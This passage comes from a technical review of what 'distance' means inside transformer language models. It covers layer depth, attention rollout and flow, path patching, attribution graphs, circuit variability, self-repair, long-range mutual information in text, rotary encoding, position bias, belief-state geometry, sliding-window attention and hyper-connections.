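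Findings about relative depth don't hold for every kind of transformer either. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the layer-skipping test on seven families of protein models. Late layers generally had little effect on later computation, and in most families this pattern was stronger in larger models. In ESM3, though, the layers with the least effect were mainly at the beginning.

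So relative depth is a better basis for comparison than the raw layer gap, provided the models are similar. For a claim about a particular feature, matching the layers empirically would be safer.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

Sanford and colleagues' result shows that chains of lookups with more hops need more layers, which gives depth a meaning that doesn't depend on any of these measures. To test whether trained language models use their layers this way, Csordás and colleagues computed a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation at future tokens. If layers 10 and 20 had equal effects and no other layer had any, the score would be 15. They compared questions with different numbers of hops from a dataset called MQuAKE, and maths problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with the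 number of hops or the difficulty. Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent increase from HellaSwag to school maths to competition maths.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which gave a different answer. The test used short stories about families, such as one in which Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single word. The stories required between two and ten hops.

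Curth and colleagues found that in several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. They also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original state at one layer and position, to trace where the model held the information. With longer chains, models generally began to combine information across tokens earlier, and so used more layers to do it. The researchers describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited, but it was clearer after they fine-tuned models on the task.

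The negative results are less conclusive than they look, partly because models may not answer such questions one hop at a time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested perhaps the simplest two-hop question, in which a model must identify who was born in the same year as someone and then retrieve that person's birth year. Transformers with fewer than 8 billion parameters performed near chance when they had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. If a model can't chain facts internally, we can learn little from adding hops about how it would use its layers to do so.

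Reasoning steps need not appear in order across layers, even when a model answers correctly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looked for the earliest layer at which one can decode each entity in a chain. For four-hop questions that GPT-J answered correctly, the final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 9.5 on average, and the first intermediate entity only from layer 13.0. This makes it hard to treat the layer number as a count of reasoning steps, although an entity may be present before the method can detect it.

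The expected effect may also be small. In Sanford and colleagues' construction, going from two hops to ten takes only two extra layers, which would be easy to miss in a model with 80 layers. Csordás and colleagues did find that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps. It seems that training can make depth correspond to steps of computation, but that ordinary pretraining doesn't do so reliably.

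### Adding up attention

Attention paths are a natural alternative to counting layers, because information moves between tokens only through attention. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced two methods for tracing this movement, *attention rollout* and *attention flow*. Both treat attention weights as links between positions in successive layers and add a link from each position to itself to represent the residual stream.

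For rollout, one averages the attention matrix A over the heads in a layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) writes the next step as Â = 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. One then multiplies these matrices across the layers. Suppose a model with two layers reads three tokens and has the following average attention weights:

| Attention from | To tokens 1, 2 and 3 in layer 1 | To tokens 1, 2 and 3 in layer 2 |
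|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 |

Token 3 never attends to token 1. After averaging with the identity, its weights in layer 2 are (0, 0.4, 0.6). In layer 1, the weights are (0.4, 0.6, 0) for token 2 and (0, 0.2, 0.8) for token 3. The rollout for token 3 is therefore

0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0.2, 0.8) = (0.16, 0.36, 0.48).

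The 0.16 is what reaches token 3 from token 1 by way of token 2.

Attention flow treats the same links as pipes and computes the most that could pass from one end to the other. The route from token 1 to token 3 has two pipes, each of capacity 0.4, so the flow is 0.4. Rollout multiplies the weights along a route, so long routes count for little, whereas flow depends only on the narrowest pipe. Flow also takes far more computation, because doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by sixteen for flow and by four for rollout.

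Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity, which halves the contribution of the residual link at every layer. After 12 layers, the path that never uses attention has a weight of only 1/4,096, although the actual residual stream doesn't scale down what it carries forward. Rollout weight also accumulates on the first token, because that token can attend only to itself. If the two layers in the example were repeated six times, rollout would assign 93% of token 3's final state to token 1.

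Attention weights also don't show what a head copies. Li and Subramani describe a head in Llama 3.2 3B that puts 7.9 times as much attention on the marker at the start of the text as on the rest of the prompt. Rollout counts this as a strong path whether or not the head takes anything useful from the marker.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout only to describe how attention spreads, not how the hidden states evolve. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on models that generate text, for which it wasn't designed. On the task of finding the part of a passage that supports an answer, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output.

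### Paths through components and features

More recent methods track what components write as well as where heads attend. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the Mary and John circuit using *path patching*, which requires two prompts that call for different answers. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but substitutes values from the second along a single path, such as from one head to the queries of another. The other heads keep their original outputs. If the answer shifts, that path matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues let the MLP layers respond to the change, so a path they treat as direct between two heads can run through several MLPs.

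Ferrando and Voita's 2024 method, *information-flow routes*, needs only one ordinary run of the model. It starts at the final prediction and works backwards, keeping each attention or MLP operation that contributed more than a threshold amount to the state above it.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced *attribution graphs*, whose nodes are features. To build one, they replace the model's MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a trained substitute in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later layers. For a given prompt, they then fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. This makes each feature's direct effect on another linear, so they can calculate it exactly within the substitute model.

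Each method gives path length a different meaning.

| Method | What the path connects | What counts as one step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout and flow | Positions in successive layers | A move to another position |
| Path patching | Components that the researcher has chosen | One component reading another's output |
| Information-flow routes | States of the stream at each layer and position | An operation that passes the threshold |
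| Attribution graphs | Features, input tokens and the prediction | A direct linear effect, across any number of layers |

These methods differ in how they represent the induction circuit, in which head 4.11 leaves a mark that head 7.10 uses to find "c". Path patching can test the link from 4.11 to the keys of 7.10 and would count it as one step. An attribution graph of the original kind omits this link, because the mark affects only where 7.10 attends and the method holds attention fixed. Rollout would show a two-step path from the first "b" to the second, as if "b" itself had moved, although 7.10 copies "c".

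The choice of features also affects the length. Patrawala and colleagues point out that a single cross-layer feature can represent both what one layer writes and how the next corrects it. A graph of components would need at least two nodes to represent both.

### One prompt, one set of paths

A path found on one prompt may be absent on another. Li and Subramani tested how much circuits vary between examples of the same task, using six tasks with 1,000 examples each. For each example, they defined the circuit as the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated effect on the answer. They then measured what fraction of these nodes also appeared in at least half of the other circuits for that task.

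The median was 89% with one estimation method and 78% with another when the nodes were whole heads and MLP layers, but about 4% with either method when they were single neurons. (These circuits are sets of nodes, but a path changes if the nodes along it change.) In one model, Li and Subramani also tried features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to split the stream into interpretable directions. The resulting circuits were only slightly more consistent than those made of neurons.

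Averaging over many prompts could make attention paths a property of the model, but this works best for large components, whose circuits are not very specific to a task. Removing a task's own component circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers, which may perform general operations that any task needs. Neuron circuits were much more specific. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27–29 percentage points more than removing another task's.

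The circuit also depends on the estimation method. For the same task, the component circuits found with the two methods shared only 23% of their combined nodes, while circuits found with one of the methods for two different tasks shared 56%. A distance based on attention paths therefore depends on the prompt, the choice of nodes and the method. A claim that two positions are far apart would have to specify all three, and a claim about the model would also need a sample of prompts.

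### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later ones often make up for part of the loss. This *self-repair* complicates almost every experiment described so far. Suppose a head adds 10 units of evidence for the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the evidence falls by only 6 and the head appears less important than it is. A test that compares what later layers write would instead count the neuron's change of 4 as part of the head's influence.

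Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the opposition is part of the model's normal operation, rather than the work of backup neurons that switch on only after damage. If it came from such backups, skipping a layer would reveal connections that the intact model never uses. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then scaled these neurons' signal by a factor λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution E_r of each later neuron or direction r to the verdict.

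A backup would stay flat and then rise once the signal was weak enough. Instead, contributions followed a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is what r contributes when the signal is absent and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, which means that they pushed against the signal even in the undamaged model. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values reasonably well.

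These findings suggest that much of what looks like repair is an existing connection, so experiments that detect it are measuring something real. But the findings cover only one kind of task, directions chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and signals within the normal range. The linear relationship breaks down outside that range, and skipping a whole layer may well push signals beyond it. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's entire contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote part of it back, but they caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally reaches.

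Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a component to zero or to its average value changes its signal by a different amount on each prompt, so the ablation effects of two components may not be comparable, even within one study. Their results offer some support for using the weights as a guide. The match between a direction's input weights and what the main neurons write predicted the size of γ_r fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

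An ablation with no effect on the output doesn't establish independence, which is what both the Lightcone Theorem and the mediation condition for natural latents are about. If one route from a component adds 4 units to the output and another subtracts 4, removing the component leaves the output unchanged, even though both routes carry information about the component.

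## What statistics of text and activations show about token position

Of the four candidates, the token gap is the most like physical distance, because text has an order before any model reads it. Measurements show that distant passages share much more than a few facts such as the topic and the language. A long text therefore differs from a gas, whose distant parts share little beyond properties such as temperature and pressure. Inside a transformer, a large gap does not necessarily weaken one token's influence on another.

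### How information falls with the gap

To measure the mutual information between characters d places apart, one goes through a large body of text and counts how often each pair of characters occurs at that separation. If P(a,b) is the share of pairs with a first and b second, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares of the single characters, then

I(d) = Σ P(a,b) log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs. This takes a lot of text, because chance fluctuations in the counts look like information. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used about a billion pairs for an alphabet of 93 characters.

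In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) found that I(d), the mutual information between symbols d positions apart, falls roughly as a power law in English and French text, music by Bach and the human genome. Under a power law, the information falls by the same factor each time the gap doubles, whereas in a Markov chain it decays exponentially, falling by the same factor with each added step.

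Lin and Tegmark's proof for Markov chains uses the matrix M of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. M^τ gives the probabilities after τ steps. Their dependence on the starting state shrinks as λ₂^τ, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of M. Mutual information depends on the square of this dependence, so it falls as λ₂^(2τ). For the line of people who each misreport a coin toss 10% of the time, λ₂ = 0.8, so each extra person eventually multiplies the information by 0.64. The same limit applies to a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state follows a Markov chain and produces the visible symbols.

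The table compares the two laws, with the information at a gap of 100 characters set to 1. Lin and Tegmark plotted the exponential next to their data. The exponent 0.5 comes from a model of a magnet at its critical point, and they found that model's curve similar to the curves for text. Scheibner and colleagues measured the exponent 0.12 on C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Gap in characters | Exponential, e^(−d/6) | Power law, d^(−0.5) | Power law, d^(−0.12) |
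|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁷¹⁷ | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Not all of this long-range information concerns what a text is about. Lin and Tegmark noticed that much of it seemed to come from poems in their French sample and from markup in Wikipedia. Scheibner and colleagues found less information in their own Wikipedia sample than in C4, and signs that it fell more sharply beyond 1,000 characters.

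Grammar might explain the power law, but a measurement on real sentences conflicts with this explanation. In a toy language that Lin and Tegmark describe, a speaker starts with one symbol, replaces it with several new ones, and repeats this for every symbol. Two symbols d places apart then have a common ancestor roughly log d generations back, so if the information between them falls exponentially with the number of generations, it falls as a power of d. The real distance would then be the one in the family tree, and the gap in the text would be a proxy for it. This explanation requires the information to fall exponentially along the tree, but *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measured the information between grammatical tags along the syntactic structure of real sentences and found a power law there too.

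### Does distant text add anything new?

I(d) can fall slowly even when a reader doesn't need the distant text. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token forever. Any two tokens in it share all their information, however far apart they are, but a reader who has seen the latest token learns nothing more from the earlier ones.

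Chen and colleagues measure how many bits of information the first half of a passage provides about the second. They can't count how often every possible block of text occurs, so they estimate this quantity with a language model. The model scores the second half with and without the first half as context, and the difference between the scores is the estimate. This estimate grows as a power L^β of the passage's length L.

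*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended this to documents of about 131,000 tokens and found exponents of 0.60–0.66 for books and 0.56–0.63 for scientific papers. It puts the range in Chen and colleagues' work at about 0.57–0.76. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the length of the blocks multiplies the information they share by about 1.5, and making them a thousand times longer multiplies it by about 63.

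The two blocks touch, so some of what they share comes from words close to the cut. To isolate distant text, Lufkin and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the next 32 tokens when its context grows from C bytes to 2C. The improvement shrank with distance but never disappeared. In prose, each doubling of C reduced it by only about 17–23%. In computer code, it stayed flat up to about 1,000 bytes and then declined.

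Even tens of thousands of characters of intervening text don't form a Markov blanket between a word and the text before them. Scheibner and colleagues make the same argument for C4 up to about 10,000 characters. Correlations can reach further than direct dependence, but if direct dependence had a maximum range, context beyond that range would stop improving predictions, as it seemed to in poetry.

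All these figures depend on how well language models predict text. Lufkin and colleagues caution that their estimate might not equal the true mutual information, or even bound it, but four models from two families gave very similar curves. Chen and colleagues expect the true exponents to be higher than their estimates, because distant dependencies are the hardest for a model to learn.

### How small can the summary be?

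Let X and Y be the two blocks and Λ a summary that mediates between them with error ε_med. Then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Λ) + I(X;Y | Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + ε_med.

A mediator therefore needs at least as many bits as the blocks share, minus the error. If the shared information grows as L^0.6, a summary of fixed size cannot mediate between the two halves of a text once the text is long enough. Chen and colleagues derive a similar bound for a model's memory, which must grow at least as fast as the shared information. A transformer's key-value cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, so it easily meets this condition.

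The summary can still be much smaller than the text. When the blocks become a thousand times longer, its minimum size grows only 63-fold, so it needs about one-sixteenth as many bits per character. This is far less compression than replacing a description of every molecule in a room with one temperature.

Scheibner and colleagues raise the possibility that the information may grow only because readers learn a few global facts more and more precisely. In this case, the words depend on a hidden variable common to the whole text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow gain from longer contexts to a reader's remaining uncertainty about the text's effective grammar. Its theory fits the data equally well over a wide range of settings, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

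An older result that Lufkin and colleagues cite counts against the idea that distant passages share only a short list of global facts. If a finite number of parameters describes the source, the information two passages share grows only as the logarithm of their length. For a coin of unknown bias, ten times as many tosses add only about 1.7 bits to what two batches share. Power-law growth that continued indefinitely would rule out any fixed number of parameters, although a long list could imitate it over the lengths tested. Small summaries such as the topic may well exist, but they leave out much of what one passage reveals about a distant one.

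Exact repetition probably accounts for part of the remainder. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, models become almost certain of a growing share of tokens. A repeated surname would have this effect, because the model could copy its spelling from the earlier text but could not infer it from a description of the topic.

### How rotary encoding enters attention

*Rotary position encoding* is the rotation of queries and keys that many newer models use in place of GPT-2's position vectors. Suppose a head has queries and keys of 128 numbers. The model groups these into 64 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position i and a key at position j, one pair contributes

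|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

to the match between them, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the arrows, φ is the angle between them before turning, and θ is the turn per token. Both arrows turn, so only the gap i − j matters.

The pairs of dimensions in rotary position embeddings rotate at very different speeds. In the original design, the fastest pair completes a full turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. An attention head that relies on fast pairs can pick out the token just before the current one. In the slowest pair, if the query and key vectors point the same way before rotation, their dot product at a gap of 2,000 tokens is still 97% of its value at zero gap.

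If a head used all 64 pairs of dimensions equally, and all were aligned at a gap of zero, they would rotate out of alignment as the gap grew and the attention score would tend to fall. Which pairs a head uses depends on training, so rotary encoding makes this decay easy to learn but doesn't impose it. Rotary encoding also doesn't rotate the value vectors, so the gap can change how much a head attends to a token but not what it copies from that token.

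### Early, late and middle tokens

Language models often find facts near the beginning or end of a long prompt but miss those in the middle. Several theoretical papers trace this "lost in the middle" effect partly to the architecture.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask gives early tokens more weight, as counting attention paths also suggested. In a text of 1,000 tokens where each position attends evenly to itself and everything before it, every token has a weight of 0.001 in the final position's average after one layer. After two layers, the first token has a weight of 0.0075, the 500th 0.0007 and the last 0.000001. Rotary encoding can counteract this bias by weakening attention to distant tokens.

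Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds the residual connections and finds a U-shape in an untrained model with no positional encoding. In the example, if half of each layer's result comes from the position's own stream, as in attention rollout, the weights become 0.0024 for the first token, 0.0007 for the 500th and 0.25 for the last. Chowdhury argues that this starting point makes it hard for a model to learn to use the middle of the context, but doesn't claim that the bias is impossible to overcome.

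*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the mask, the residual connections and positional encoding, and also gets broad profiles that are often U-shaped. The theory uses rollout, which doesn't account for what heads copy. In these models, influence doesn't simply decline with the token gap. In the example, the first token has 3.5 times the weight of the 500th, although it is twice as far from the end.

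### Copying a name exactly

A model can repeat an unusual surname thousands of tokens after it last appeared. Attention weights grow exponentially with the match between query and key. For a head to put 90% of its weight on one position when N others match equally poorly, that position must score ln(9N) higher than the others. This difference is 9.1 when N is 1,000 and 11.4 when N is 10,000, so ten times as much text raises it by only 2.3.

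The head then reads the value stored at the name's position, as an induction head does. The name doesn't have to pass through the tokens in between, so it doesn't degrade along the way.

Distance in the text therefore differs from distance in the model. Distance in the text describes how much information words at a given gap carry about each other, averaged over many texts, while one attention step in the model can cover any gap in the context. Scheibner and colleagues compare a transformer without positional encoding to a mean-field theory in physics, in which elements interact regardless of their separation.

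A model can still learn some of the text's distance structure during training. In a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. If a distant token has little influence in a trained model, the cause could be the statistics of the text, incomplete learning or position bias.

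### Belief states

Text statistics measure how much information the past contains about the future, but not what a model retains of it. For an artificial process, one can calculate what an ideal predictor should retain and look for it in the residual stream. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this with Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At every step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then produces the resulting state's own letter with probability 0.85 or either of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each.

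An ideal reader tracks the probability of each hidden state given all the letters so far. These probabilities are called the *belief state*. After one A, they are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A raises the first to 97%, while a B instead would give 36%, 59% and 5%. Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points that Mess3 can reach form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final residual stream to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in a plane within the stream. It emerged gradually during training, and the map also worked on held-out inputs. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

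For Mess3, the next-letter probabilities alone determine the belief state, so the model might represent only those probabilities and nothing about later letters. A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. Distances between the model's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The layers together held the full set of beliefs, though no single layer did.

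A belief state summarizes everything in the earlier letters that helps predict later ones. It covers both the near and the far future, but in Mess3 the near future dominates because the current state's influence is multiplied by 0.85 at each step, falling to 20% after ten steps and 0.03% after fifty. The transformer's context was also only ten tokens long. The experiment shows that a model can learn the right summary for prediction, but it doesn't show which part of that summary would matter for predicting distant letters.

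Large models form belief states too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83–0.99. Replacing a belief in the residual stream with an unrelated one made predictions much worse, which is good evidence that the models use these representations. The relevant past was again short. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a reader who remembers only the last three to five letters.

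*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic text and a slower hidden variable. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, moving to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on this prose represented the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the direction in recent words, with a modest gain from learning how the direction moves.

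Jerpelea also describes a 2026 follow-up to the Mess3 study, in which several hidden processes jointly produced the text and the model represented its beliefs about each process in separate, nearly perpendicular subspaces. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separate beliefs about two interacting agents, and evidence that the model relies on them. If models also separate slow variables from fast ones, subspaces of the residual stream could help isolate the information that matters across a large token gap. Shai and colleagues expect a full set of beliefs about real language to need more dimensions than the stream has, so the model would have to compress them.

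### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks position in text that breaks lines at a fixed width. If a line has room for 50 characters and already contains 42, a ten-character word must go on the next line. The model has to compute this from tokens, without access to the characters.

Attention heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions harmed predictions mainly where a line break came next. Substituting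 the average from a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, and the similarity falls as the difference between the counts grows. It then rises again because a long curve has been fitted into a few dimensions. The angle between two vectors therefore indicates distance in the text only for nearby counts.

A second curve represents the width of the line. The query and key matrices of *boundary heads* rotate the two curves into alignment with a small offset, so these heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone can't distinguish five remaining characters from seventeen.

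So a transformer can learn and use a measure of distance in characters instead of tokens. This character count restarts on every line, so it provides little information about distant text. The line width is more useful over long distances. Each completed line gives an estimate of it, which helps predict line breaks much later in the document, whatever the words are. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the estimates from different lines.

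## Models built with a distance

In an ordinary transformer, one attention step can link tokens any distance apart in the context, and every layer adds to the same residual stream. Engineers have changed both features, mostly to save memory or stabilise training, and researchers have also trained networks whose neurons have positions in space. Comparing these models with ordinary ones shows how much of the distance in a model comes from its design.

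### Limiting how far back a head can look

In *sliding-window attention*, a head reads only the last W positions, including its own, so it can look back at most W − 1 tokens. Information can still travel further in several steps. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, worked out the maximum. Before the first layer, the stream at each position depends only on that position's token, so the reach R_0 is zero. Each layer then reads states that already contain information from their own windows, which adds W − 1:

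R_{l+1} = R_l + (W − 1), which gives R_L = L(W − 1) after L layers.

Mistral 7B v0.1, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and a 4,096-token attention window, so its maximum reach is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a current open model with 30 billion parameters, has 52 layers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a repeating pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one full-attention layer that covers the whole text. If all 52 layers used the 2,048-token window, the maximum reach would be 52 × 2,047 = 106,444 tokens.

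The state graph has a node for each layer and position. In an ordinary transformer, all embeddings are adjacent in this graph, but with a window in every layer, no edge would span more than W − 1 tokens. In the all-window version of Muse Glimmer, two embeddings 100,000 tokens apart would be 49 edges apart. The token gap would then be a distance of the kind the Lightcone Theorem uses, although the states would still be deterministic and the theorem would still require added noise. The graph also covers only what the model computes, and would need extra edges to represent the long-range dependence in text that people wrote.

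The window also limits the key-value cache. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) found in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* that Mistral's cache stops growing at 4,095 positions, or 512 MiB. While the model generates text, this cache is a Markov blanket of fixed size between past and future, like the state of a recurrent network. A token beyond the maximum reach can affect the next prediction only through the words that came in between. So the Telephone Theorem, which is trivial for an ever-growing cache, is not trivial here.

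### How much gets through

Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked Mistral for it at the end. The model succeeded in all 72 trials in which the number was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 in which it was at least 4,098 tokens away. On this task, Mistral's reach was therefore one attention window, although its 32 layers could in theory extend it to 32 windows.

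Much of the shortfall may come from the residual path. In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model in which every head spreads its attention evenly over its window. Without a residual path, each layer would move influence back by half a window on average. After 32 layers with Mistral's window, most of the influence on the final state would come from tokens about 52,000 to 79,000 positions back, and recent tokens would have little effect. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes the same argument.

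The residual path keeps influence close to home. Suppose each layer's result is a mixture,

h_new = α h_old + (1 − α) × attention output,

with α = 0.95, a value within the range that Deng and colleagues consider typical. A signal from more than one window back needs at least two attention steps, and each step multiplies its weight by 0.05. Deng and colleagues conclude that influence falls to 1% at about 1.5 windows, however many layers the model has.

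That conclusion underestimates the effect of depth, because a signal can take its two steps in any two of the 32 layers, which gives 496 combinations. Across all possible routes, the average distance is 0.8 windows, and it grows in proportion to the number of layers. The effective reach is still far below the maximum of 32 windows. About 7% of the influence comes from more than two windows back, and less than 1% from more than three.

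Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so they might pass a particular fact along more reliably than an even spread would. DeLise and Cromelin tested five models with a cache of only 512 tokens. Each model had to pick a secret code from four candidates after the code had left the cache, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Immediately after the code left, Muse Glimmer was right in 98% of trials, Mistral 7B in 95% and Llama 3.1 8B in 79%. Eight tokens later, the figures were 96%, 89% and 56%, and the two small Qwen models were near chance.

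In a harder version, the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window. When the instruction identifying the code came less than a window before it, Muse Glimmer averaged 95% and Mistral 54%. When the instruction came at least a window before the code, they averaged 63% and 40%. Some information therefore does travel by relay. However, the code was never more than about 1.5 windows from the end, although the instruction could be two windows further back. Choosing among four candidates is also easier than recalling five digits, since a vague trace of the code may be enough.

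### Adding full attention back

A single full-attention layer removes the limit on reach. In Muse Glimmer, the first three layers can reach back at most 6,141 tokens, but the fourth has no such limit, so any two embeddings are at most seven edges apart in the model's state graph: three up, one across and three down. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* lists 60 layers and a window of 1,024 tokens. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* counts ten full-attention layers among the 60, one after every five windowed layers. The greatest distance between embeddings is therefore 11 edges, however long the text.

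Retrieval tests are consistent with this. *INTRA* (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to use attention windows in all 32 layers. With a 4,096-token window, the model's retrieval score fell from 1.000 in texts of about 4,000 tokens to 0.111 in texts of about 32,000. Among the sparse designs *INTRA* compared, concentrating global attention in four layers gave the best retrieval.

The windows still affect what the full-attention layers do. In Muse Glimmer, those layers have no positional encoding, so they need another source of information about distance. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely mechanism. If heads average over a window of 64 tokens, the outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, while outputs 64 or more positions apart share none. For a window of W tokens, the similarity between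 outputs d positions apart therefore falls roughly as 1 − d/W. This pattern enters the residual stream, and later full-attention layers use it to favour recent tokens.

Dawes and colleagues measured the pattern in models with up to 350 million parameters and found that it strengthened during training. In these models, the angle between two stream vectors indicates the token gap, at least on average and within the range of the windows.

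The effect on performance depends on the window size. In Dawes and colleagues' models, smaller windows gave a lower prediction loss. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* also found that large windows can harm performance on long texts, but very small ones harm it even on short texts. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) reports scores on a 2025 maths competition of 27.7 with a 2,048-token window, 33.9 with a 4,096-token window and 34.2 with full attention. At a length of 128,000 tokens, the 4,096-token version generated text more than eleven times as fast as full attention, though its answers were about 50% longer.

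### Several lanes instead of one stream

*Hyper-connections* replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, or lanes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l),

where each row of X is one lane and F_l is the layer's computation. A_l determines how much the layer reads from each lane, C_l how much it writes to each, and B_l how the lanes mix on the way to the next layer. An ordinary transformer has one lane, with A, B and C all equal to one.

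If one layer writes only to the first lane and a later layer reads only from the second, the write can't reach the later layer unless the lanes mix in between. So two layers can be far apart even when they write to and read from the same directions. How fast that distance disappears depends on B.

The lanes can become unbalanced or collapse in deep networks when nothing limits the mixing, according to *Resource-efficient Semantic Coding Schemes with Manifold-constrained Hyper-connections* (2026). At DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) addressed this instability in *mHC* by requiring that B have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns add up to one. DeepSeek-V4 uses their method.

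Suppose there are two lanes, and at each layer each lane keeps 90% of its content and passes 10% to the other. A write of 1 to the first lane becomes 0.9 and 0.1 after one layer, and about 0.55 and 0.45 after ten. The total stays at 1 however many layers pass, but the difference between the lanes, which shows which lane received the write, shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per layer. Inverting the mixing matrix B would recover the original split, but later writes can easily swamp a small difference. In a real model, B differs between layers and can depend on the input, and the difference fades little if B stays close to the identity.

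The restriction has drawbacks. *mHC-lite* (2026) notes that the method repeats a normalisation procedure 20 times to compute the mixing, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that it limits what the model can express.

### Reading earlier layers directly

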